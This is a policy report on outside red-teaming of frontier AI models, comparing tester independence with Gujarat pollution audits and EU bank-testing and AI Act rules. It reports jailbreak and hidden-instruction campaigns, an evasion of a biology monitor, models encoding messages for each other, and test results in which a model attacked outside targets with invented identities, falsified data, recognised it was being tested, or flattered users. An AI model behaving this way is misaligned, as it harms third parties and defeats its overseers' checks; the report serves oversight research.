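
After the campaign, staff check whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They also turn some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like the red teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused the bad ones or rewritten them safely. Testers also noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode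 text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into random-looking strings. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encode a message for another to read.

An automated test takes little effort to repeat on each new model, whereas human testers would have to start again. But it mainly covers known kinds of attack, so OpenAI would still have needed a person to notice the imitated voice.

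### More than 400 testers for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. CyberScoop quoted the card at launch as saying 9,000 hours, but an OpenAI spokesperson also gave SC Media the lower figure. At 5,000 hours, the average tester worked for about 12 and a half hours. Some groups did far more, and their tasks and access varied widely:

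| Testers | Task and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security | Plan violent attacks, comparing unlabelled answers from GPT-5 and the older o3 | They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time |
| Two outside groups, for two weeks | Hide instructions in material that ChatGPT reads from connected services | 47 reports, of which 10 were notable |
| 19 people with biology PhDs, for ten days | Get help with biological weapons through the API | 46 possible jailbreaks, three of them with practically useful information |
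| FAR.AI, a research organisation, for 80 hours | Get past the biology safeguards through the API | Several partial weaknesses and one possible route past the monitoring, which made the answers much worse |
| Contestants on a platform run by the security firm Gray Swan | Answer ten sets of questions about biological weapons | 277 good jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts |
| UK AISI | Attack the safeguards with inside information about their design | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every layer |

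Before release, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles connected services in response to some of the hidden-instruction attacks, and it planned further work on others. It was still patching UK AISI's complete jailbreak when it published the card.

The comparison with o3 helps determine whether a new model is worse than the last one. It doesn't show that GPT-5 is safe, because testers can prefer the less detailed of two dangerous answers. In a similar comparison on biological weapons, testers judged GPT-5 safer 60 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of 53 to 67 per cent.

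The 19 biologists found three practically useful results in about 380 hours, or one for roughly every 127 hours of work. At that rate, a lone professional with the six weeks that RAND's OC2 level allows could expect about two. But OpenAI says its monitor, which checks answers before users see them, would have blocked all three, as well as 58 of the 60 Gray Swan examples that staff reviewed. The other two turned out to be grading errors. The biologists shared their discoveries in a chat channel, as a criminal group might, but few criminal groups have so many people with biology PhDs.

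UK AISI had seen the monitor's design, its policy on biological content and its reasoning when judging answers. FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced good answers. Governments and bounty hunters differed in a similar way in the tests of Anthropic's classifiers, and in both cases it is hard to separate the effects of access and skill. OpenAI argues that anyone using the real service to develop UK AISI's attack would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account. These safeguards protect more against someone who develops an attack than against someone who buys a finished one.

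Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5, using more than 70 of its own experts and nearly a million automated hostile conversations. The team rated GPT-5 among OpenAI's safest models but found that it could respond better to some people in mental distress. Microsoft is outside OpenAI but sells access to OpenAI's models, so it has a commercial interest in their success as well as in finding their faults.

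After GPT-5 launched, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, SC Media reported. Jailbreaking the model does not necessarily defeat the separate biology monitor, but 400 testers are few compared with the public, who may find attacks the testers missed.

### Fewer findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used four private red-teaming firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. They had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see part of the system's inner workings. The testing API showed which layer of safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could concentrate on layers that seemed weak. Many of the testers already knew OpenAI's policies from earlier launches, which saves time but could also lead them to reuse familiar attacks.

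None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack counted only if it got the model to give help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the work well. For hacking, OpenAI tried the attack first on a few exercises from ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on known browser flaws, and then on the whole set. The criteria sensibly exclude attacks that make the model useless, but they could also exclude an attack that works on only one step. OpenAI says it keeps track of such failures where the step matters.

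OpenAI doesn't say how many people the firms assigned or how long they worked. Without the hours, readers can't estimate how rare jailbreaks are, though they can for Anthropic's first bounty.

OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. The searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which the outside firms' testing API did not reveal. One part of the work used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, counting only the model under attack. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported over 700,000 such hours. OpenAI's searches therefore had more information and far more attempts than any outside team was likely to have.

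Outsiders still contributed through Gray Swan, which tested Astra with 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks selected from its public contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan thus turned contestants' past discoveries into a repeatable test, much as Ahmad and colleagues recommend.

Irregular, the security firm whose staff wrote *AI Security Priorities*, measured Astra's hacking ability. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. It failed on fully hardened targets and on all seven of the hardest challenges. SecureBio found that the protected version refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should refuse,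 up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked slightly more harmless requests.

UK AISI tested whether the model itself would act dangerously. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into somebody else's project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be, so the institute can't yet say how it would behave against real ones.

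### Confidentiality, pay and a head start

Outside testers learn about products before competitors and customers do, so they usually work under contract. OpenAI described its terms in November 2025. Outside organisations sign non-disclosure agreements so that the company can show them confidential material. They may publish their findings, but OpenAI first reviews the text for confidential information and factual accuracy. It offers payment or free use of its models, and no payment depends on the result. Some organisations decline the money as a matter of policy.

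The terms are stricter for individuals in the Red Teaming Network. When OpenAI invited applications in 2023, it promised to pay members for the projects they joined, but warned that the work was often subject to non-disclosure agreements or might stay confidential indefinitely. If OpenAI ignores a warning, a tester who knows about it may be unable to say so publicly.

A review for factual accuracy can improve a report, because outsiders misunderstand systems they have used for only a few days. It is harder for outsiders to judge the removal of confidential material, as the cut in METR's account of the gpt-oss review showed. A tester's freedom under such terms depends on how broadly the company defines "confidential".

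Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak can help criminals before the company has fixed it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control of such information. They also recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support for testers, who may spend days thinking like an attacker and reading disturbing material.

Ahmad and colleagues describe another problem, "picking early winners". Many red teamers have research or business interests, and early access gives them an advantage. A researcher who has used an unreleased model for a month can design a study before other researchers know what the model can do. The founder of a security start-up may learn which products will soon be obsolete. A non-disclosure agreement stops them from telling others, which may even protect their advantage.

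Opening the process to more people would spread this advantage. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers, in *Early access for safety testing*, to apply to try its next models before release, though it still chose among the applicants.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some people had less than a week to test o3, whereas testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, which also tested o3, said its testing was relatively short and used only simple tools around the model.

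OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The newspaper's sources also complained that testers often saw an earlier version than the public got, but OpenAI said the versions were practically the same. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

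The argument about efficiency is convincing for tests that already exist, but less so for finding new kinds of harm. A computer can repeat thousands of old jailbreaks overnight, and OpenAI did rerun known attacks on Astra. But Ahmad and colleagues recommend human testers for areas where nobody yet knows what a good automated test would measure.

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 and received much more background information than in earlier tests, including OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model. It tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to copy itself and operate out of human control, or to sabotage AI development. But METR also pointed out that a test just before public release misses the best time to act on such dangers, because a model can cause harm earlier, while the company is using it internally or after a thief has stolen its weights. It therefore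 wants assessments before or during training, with enough margin to cover the next round of improvements.

Outside testers again had little time with Astra. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems and will now also work inside OpenAI as an embedded evaluator, had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and did so in about half of the samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI also reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work, and it couldn't finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks.

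Short deadlines are a bigger problem when tasks are long. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending a question as a user would. An agent, however, may work for more than a day. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. An evaluator with three days could run many such attempts at once, but would have little time to read the results, change the test and start again.

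### Two competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic acted as outside testers for each other. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both accessed the models through an API, and each company relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

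OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It also found that most models from both companies flattered users or went along with their delusions to some degree.

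Few independent evaluators could match either company's experience of building and testing such models. Neither company depended on the other for income, so neither risked losing a contract by being critical. Each could also run the same tests on its own models and the other's, but both warned against treating the results as exact comparisons because each knew its own models much better.

Competitors have other reasons to be unfair. A company gains if its rival looks dangerous, but it may also go easy on the rival, hoping for the same treatment. Publishing both sets of results made obvious bias riskier. Anthropic's praise for o3 and criticism of its own models suggest that it wasn't simply looking for faults in a rival, but readers can't tell what either company chose not to test.

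The exercise covered only models that were already on sale, so it couldn't delay a release. Extending it to unreleased models would give each company an early view of its main competitor's next product, a much larger commercial advantage than an academic red teamer gets. Access to released models can also be a problem. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

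## What happens when the tested company chooses and pays the tester

A contracted red team depends for income on the company it tests and probably hopes for another contract next year, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic when they tested each other. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes AI testers more lenient. The best evidence on the general question comes from Indian factories, where economists changed who chose and paid the pollution inspectors.

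### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm.

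The rules already included protections against dishonesty. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But prices suggested that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800. Auditors and plant owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

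The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
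| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between $700 and $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants still audited under the usual rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit, and had put 73 per cent of the plants just below it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. But the colleges found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

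The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. But some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules reported 39 per cent of plants just below the limit for particles, while the colleges found only 14 per cent in that range.

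About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was nearly all in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

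Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but auditors under the new rules had already been reporting higher figures in the first year. The researchers also argue that the changes support one another. A better-paid auditor could still skip the measurements if nobody checked, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if plants chose their auditors.

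### What carries over to AI red teams

AI developers have at least as much control over their testers as the Gujarat plants had. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that developers largely decide what testers assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. OpenAI's payments don't depend on the result, but research on credit ratings suggests that the hope of future work can also affect results. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

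Some audits are priced below the cost of doing them honestly, and AI red-teaming has a similar problem. A red team with only a few days may have to skip important tests, however honest it is. In Gujarat, the central fund paid auditors enough to take all the measurements. An equivalent for AI would have to guarantee time and access to the model as well as money.

The most important difference is that a pollution limit is a fixed number, while a red team searches for faults that nobody has described yet. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the two figures. If a second red team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been lazy, unlucky or less skilled. Paying testers per fault would encourage them to report trivial ones, and there is no correct total to compare their reports with.

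A red team can also be lenient without lying. It can accept a narrow scope, try only familiar attacks and stop early, then write an accurate report of what it did. The Gujarat experiment measured false numbers, so it is weaker evidence about this kind of leniency.

One way to check a red team would be to plant faults for it to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Suppose an outside body hides ten weaknesses in a test copy of an AI product, and the red team finds six of them along with 12 genuine ones. If the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the genuine ones, the team has found about 60 per cent of the genuine ones, which means there are about 20 in total and about eight are still undiscovered. The method can't measure how well testers find kinds of weakness that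 nobody has thought to plant.

Some AI tests can be repeated, much like a pollution reading. A second laboratory can put the same fixed set of questions to the same version of a model and check whether the model refuses a similar share of harmful requests. Random re-checks could work for these tests much as they did in Gujarat.

The law also required Gujarat plants to submit audits, and those that didn't risked losing their water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30 per cent of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. Most AI testing is voluntary, so a developer that disliked a randomly assigned red team could decline the test.

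### Seventeen red teamers in China

The pressures on AI red teams are easier to see in interviews. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Nine were in-house testers, engineers or managers, five were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming firms, and one was an external expert on a government project.

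Several testers had very narrow assignments. One in-house tester at a large social media company worked on an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on his team watched for a different set of forbidden keywords, and he said that "our discussions are limited to the assigned keywords". The external expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Even a thorough test of this kind can miss every harm that doesn't involve a listed word.

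Both testers from outside firms described pressure to go easy on the defenders. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later. The other tested weather prediction software. His team paused the sensors that fed the AI system and made it report disasters that hadn't happened. At first the leaders thought the invented disasters might make good social media publicity. When the tests exposed a flaw in the basic design that the defenders couldn't fix, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

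These two accounts fit the worry about clients who pay their testers, but in-house testers had similar trouble. One described a standing joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a late release. Moving testing in-house would not solve this problem, and neither would paying outside testers through a central fund.

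Red teams often had too little status to insist on changes. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said her employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, so that regulators would focus on another company.

University researchers had more freedom to choose their methods. Two said that researchers often report their findings to regulators, which companies tend to avoid. One researcher thought in-house testers were less creative because they know how the developers trained the model and look for faults where the developers expect them.

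Seventeen interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. Only two participants came from outside firms, too few to determine whether contracted testers face more pressure than employees. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and the participants' own contacts, so the participants may share similar views. More than half had under a year's experience and may not have known why a manager rejected a finding. The managers might have described the same disputes differently. Chinese companies test for politically sensitive content under rules that most Western developers don't face, which probably explains some of the keyword lists.

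### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even an honest and thorough report does little good if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

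The researchers then narrowed these to 211 unfavourable findings about a named model or developer that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154, or 86 per cent.

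The figure may understate how often companies respond. A company would count as unresponsive if it retrained its model after a warning without saying so, or if it announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. Confidentiality agreements may stop the tester from correcting the error. Companies do sometimes document their changes, as OpenAI did after outsiders reviewed its gpt-oss study. But outsiders deciding whether to trust a model can't take undisclosed fixes into account, and for most of the significant findings, companies disclosed no fix that outsiders could check.

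The study also can't show whether companies listen more to testers they pay. A company that commissions a red team presumably wants to know about faults in its systems, and may fix them before anyone else hears of them. The study's sample excludes reports that never become public.

Some kind of government policy response followed 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. The results from Gujarat suggest that binding action matters. There, the regulator cut off electricity or threatened closure in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the excess was under half the limit. The plants that cleaned up were the ones most at risk of these penalties. More honest AI testing might therefore change little unless someone can penalise a company for ignoring the results. The Belfer Center recommends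 formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and fix the problems, and for somebody to verify the repairs, as already happens in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

### Rules for paid testers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of private auditors with deep access to AI companies and rules to protect the auditors' independence. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI or want to oversee its evaluators, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

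Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other industries, a common warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees coming from one client. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least ten to stay within 10 per cent, or seven to stay within 15. There are few leading AI developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could also take on clients outside that group. They would also keep auditing separate from consulting, since a firm that sells advice to a developer has another reason to please it.

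Other rules apply to individuals. The lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. Public registers would list financial ties. Anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would have to observe a cooling-off period. If this would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. The lead auditor might also have to sign the findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

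Evaluators have begun to adopt some of these rules themselves. METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's conditions also cover access to models and the recusal of evaluators with conflicts.

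The experience in Gujarat gives reason to doubt that such rules are enough. Auditors there were already certified, limited in how long they could serve one plant, and at risk of being struck off, but they still filed false reports on a large scale. Readers can learn from disclosure that an evaluator has a reason to be lenient, but disclosure doesn't remove that reason. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say banning payment by result is insufficient because the auditor may still hope for future work, and they want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company.

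They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating audits would be the nearest equivalent to the colleges' re-checks in Gujarat, and would work better for a fixed set of tests than for an open-ended search.

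### Few testers and few clients

The main objection to strict rules is that they could leave nobody to do the testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, and METR between 21 and 50. Many other experts hold shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Demand is also growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

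Fees from the companies they test help to keep outside evaluators in business. Without those fees, evaluators would depend more on charitable donors, who also have preferences and can withdraw their funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from the developers whose models they helped to assess. Most of the outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of donors, companies and governments.

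A small market may encourage honesty, since an evaluator caught hiding a serious fault could lose its reputation with everyone at once. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but point out that recent American history shows those incentives aren't enough without a regulator.

Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where more audit firms volunteered than the experiment needed. Any certified firm there could take the standard readings, but a firm that specialises in deception by AI systems can't replace one that employs virologists. A regulator would have to choose at random from the qualified teams, and for some subjects there may be only one or two. Testers also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and in such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year.

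Brundage and colleagues suggest expanding the pool of testers by training university researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that far more people could test AI systems than developers employ or hire, and that independent researchers can respond quickly to new problems. They can help most with products that anyone can use.

The shortage of testers is a good reason for companies to keep funding tests, but they can do so without choosing the testers. The central fund in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice what plants had been paying. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, perhaps through an industry levy, and a regulator or another outside body could choose the testers. Insurers could also pay for testing, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues discuss these options without recommending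 one, because there is still little evidence about which would work for AI.

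## European rules on who may test banks and AI models

Supervisors of European banks already have a say in who red-teams a bank and which attackers the testers imitate. The bank chooses and pays its testers, but the supervisor can reject them.

The rules come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Its article on testing, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years, unless the supervisor changes the interval. Ordinary penetration testers look for technical flaws, often in a single system. Threat-led testers imitate particular attackers who might target the company, and they test its staff and procedures as well as its computers. They attack the live systems that serve customers.

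The European Central Bank (ECB) published its TIBER-EU framework (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) in 2018, and EU lawmakers later wanted the detailed legal standards to follow it. The European Commission set out those standards in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, along with large payment companies, stock exchanges and insurers. Supervisors can exempt a company whose risks don't justify red-team testing.

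### From attacker to attestation

A test begins when the supervisor notifies the bank. The bank sets up a small control team, and within the bank only this team and top management should know about the test. Within six months, the control team lists the bank's critical functions, such as payments, and gives its reasons for leaving any out of the test. It also sets "flags", the targets the testers try to reach, such as the ability to alter a transfer. Top management and the supervisor must both approve this scope.

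A threat intelligence provider then typically spends about four weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, revealing posts by employees and ways into the building. It also writes profiles of the people or groups likely to attack the bank, covering their motives, probable targets and usual methods.

The provider turns the most severe threats into at least three complete attack scenarios. One must involve stopping a service, one corrupting data and one exposing confidential information. For a hypothetical bank that handles much of a country's payments, the scenarios might involve an extortion group shutting down the payment system, state-backed thieves altering transfers, and a foreign intelligence service reading a ministry's account records.

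The head of the control team selects the test scenarios, with advice from the provider, the testers and the supervisor's test managers. At most one scenario may involve a threat that the intelligence doesn't support, such as a method nobody has used yet. The supervisor approves the intelligence report and later the testers' attack plan.

The live attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a leg-up shouldn't include handing over a flag or switching off security controls.

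Leg-ups matter because testers have much less time than a serious attacker. The smallest permitted outside team, three people working full-time for 12 weeks, puts in about 1,440 hours, less than a third of what a criminal syndicate at RAND's OC3 level could spend. Testers must also obey the law. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the large banks the ECB supervises directly, lists blackmail and bribery among the actions contracts should forbid. A leg-up can give testers the access that a real attacker might buy from an employee.

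The testers and the security staff replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. The bank then sends the supervisor a summary and a repair plan that states the cause of each weakness and who is responsible for fixing it.

Finally, the supervisor issues an attestation, which records the dates, the functions tested and whether the bank used in-house testers. It confirms only that the test followed the rules, and the ECB emphasises that banks do not pass or fail. A bank can get an attestation even if the testers captured every flag, but may not get one if its security staff found out about the test in advance.

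### Who may test a bank

Banks that the ECB classes as significant may use only outside testers. Other companies may use in-house testers if the supervisor approves, after checking that the company has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. These companies must still use outside testers for every third test, so at one test every three years, nine years could pass between outside tests. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as in-house, so a company can't meet the requirement by adding one consultant.

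An in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members. All of them must have worked for the company, or for an IT provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months. The 12-month requirement makes it harder to hire people for a single test and count them as in-house testers.

The ECB prefers outside testers because they bring a fresh view and often have more resources and more up-to-date skills. In-house testers know which attacks the bank's alarms can detect, which a real intruder usually wouldn't know. The ECB also sees a risk that in-house testers will be less open about what they do. It recommends that an experienced outside test manager join any in-house team.

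The intelligence provider must always come from outside the bank, even when the testers are in-house. The ECB mentions the value of an outside perspective on the bank. The rule also stops in-house testers from choosing which attacker to imitate, since they might pick one the bank already knows how to stop. One outside firm may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but it must keep the two teams separate.

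The legal standards set these minimum qualifications for outside firms:

| | Intelligence provider | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| References from earlier work | 3 | 5 |
| Team | A manager and one other person | A manager and two others |
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other members' experience | 2 years each | 2 years each |
| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | 3 | 5 |

The European Union's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022) also requires testers to have insurance against misconduct and negligence, and an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage risks, including risks to the bank's confidential information. Testers must either hold a certificate from an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire an outside firm that lacks some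 of the required experience or paperwork, provided the bank takes and records steps to reduce the added risk.

Testers have to delete the passwords they obtained, remove any malicious software they installed, and keep the results secret unless they have permission to disclose them. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), they shouldn't use what they learn for other clients. The guidance recommends that the bank ask bidders to refer to it by a code name during procurement, because someone at the testing firm may know a member of the bank's security staff.

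The guidance also strongly recommends a new provider for every test. This gives a tester less hope of repeat business, but the bank still picks and pays the firm, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat picked and paid their auditors.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most advanced models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, covers both outside evaluation and protection against theft.

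Before a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it has to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale hacking, and manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Independent outside evaluators must test the model for these risks in addition to the company's own staff, with two exemptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Models that were on the market before the code appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.
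- The company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any.

The first exemption will mostly help smaller or cheaper models, because a new flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor shouldn't qualify. The second could matter more, because so few organisations can do this work. A company might also find no one willing because it offers poor terms, and the code's example of an adequate search specifies how long the call stays open but not what the company should offer.

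The first draft mentioned the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final requirement doesn't mention the office.

Evaluators must get adequate access, which may include the model's reasoning, its internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about its training and earlier test results, enough computing power, and help from engineers. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, both less than that. But because the figure is only an example, a company could argue that a particular test needs less time.

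Evaluators need relevant expertise but not accreditation. The code suggests three ways to show that expertise: a doctorate or similar research experience, having designed a recognised test for the risk, or three years' work in the field.

Unless the model is similarly safe, a separate commitment requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and meet a few other conditions, the company may not retaliate against them for their tests or published findings. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Bank testers have no comparable right to publish.

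### The attackers in the code

A signatory of the code must define a security goal that states which attackers its defences against theft should stop. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the signatory expects. The code defines the non-state threat almost exactly as RAND defines OC3, but with a budget of up to €1 million instead of $1 million.

The code doesn't explicitly mention states in this requirement. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to want its model should include that service under "other expected threat actors", but the company itself decides whether to expect one.

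Models less capable than at least one open-weight model are exempt from the security commitment, since a thief could download a better model instead. As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover stronger closed models. The exemption may be hard to apply, because a closed model can be worse than an open-weight one overall and still be better at hacking or biology.

For misuse, the code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios. If a scenario involves criminals who can retrain the model, testing it with a few clever prompts isn't enough. But the company writes the scenarios, and if it leaves those criminals out, its testers don't have to match them.

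### Signatures and enforcement

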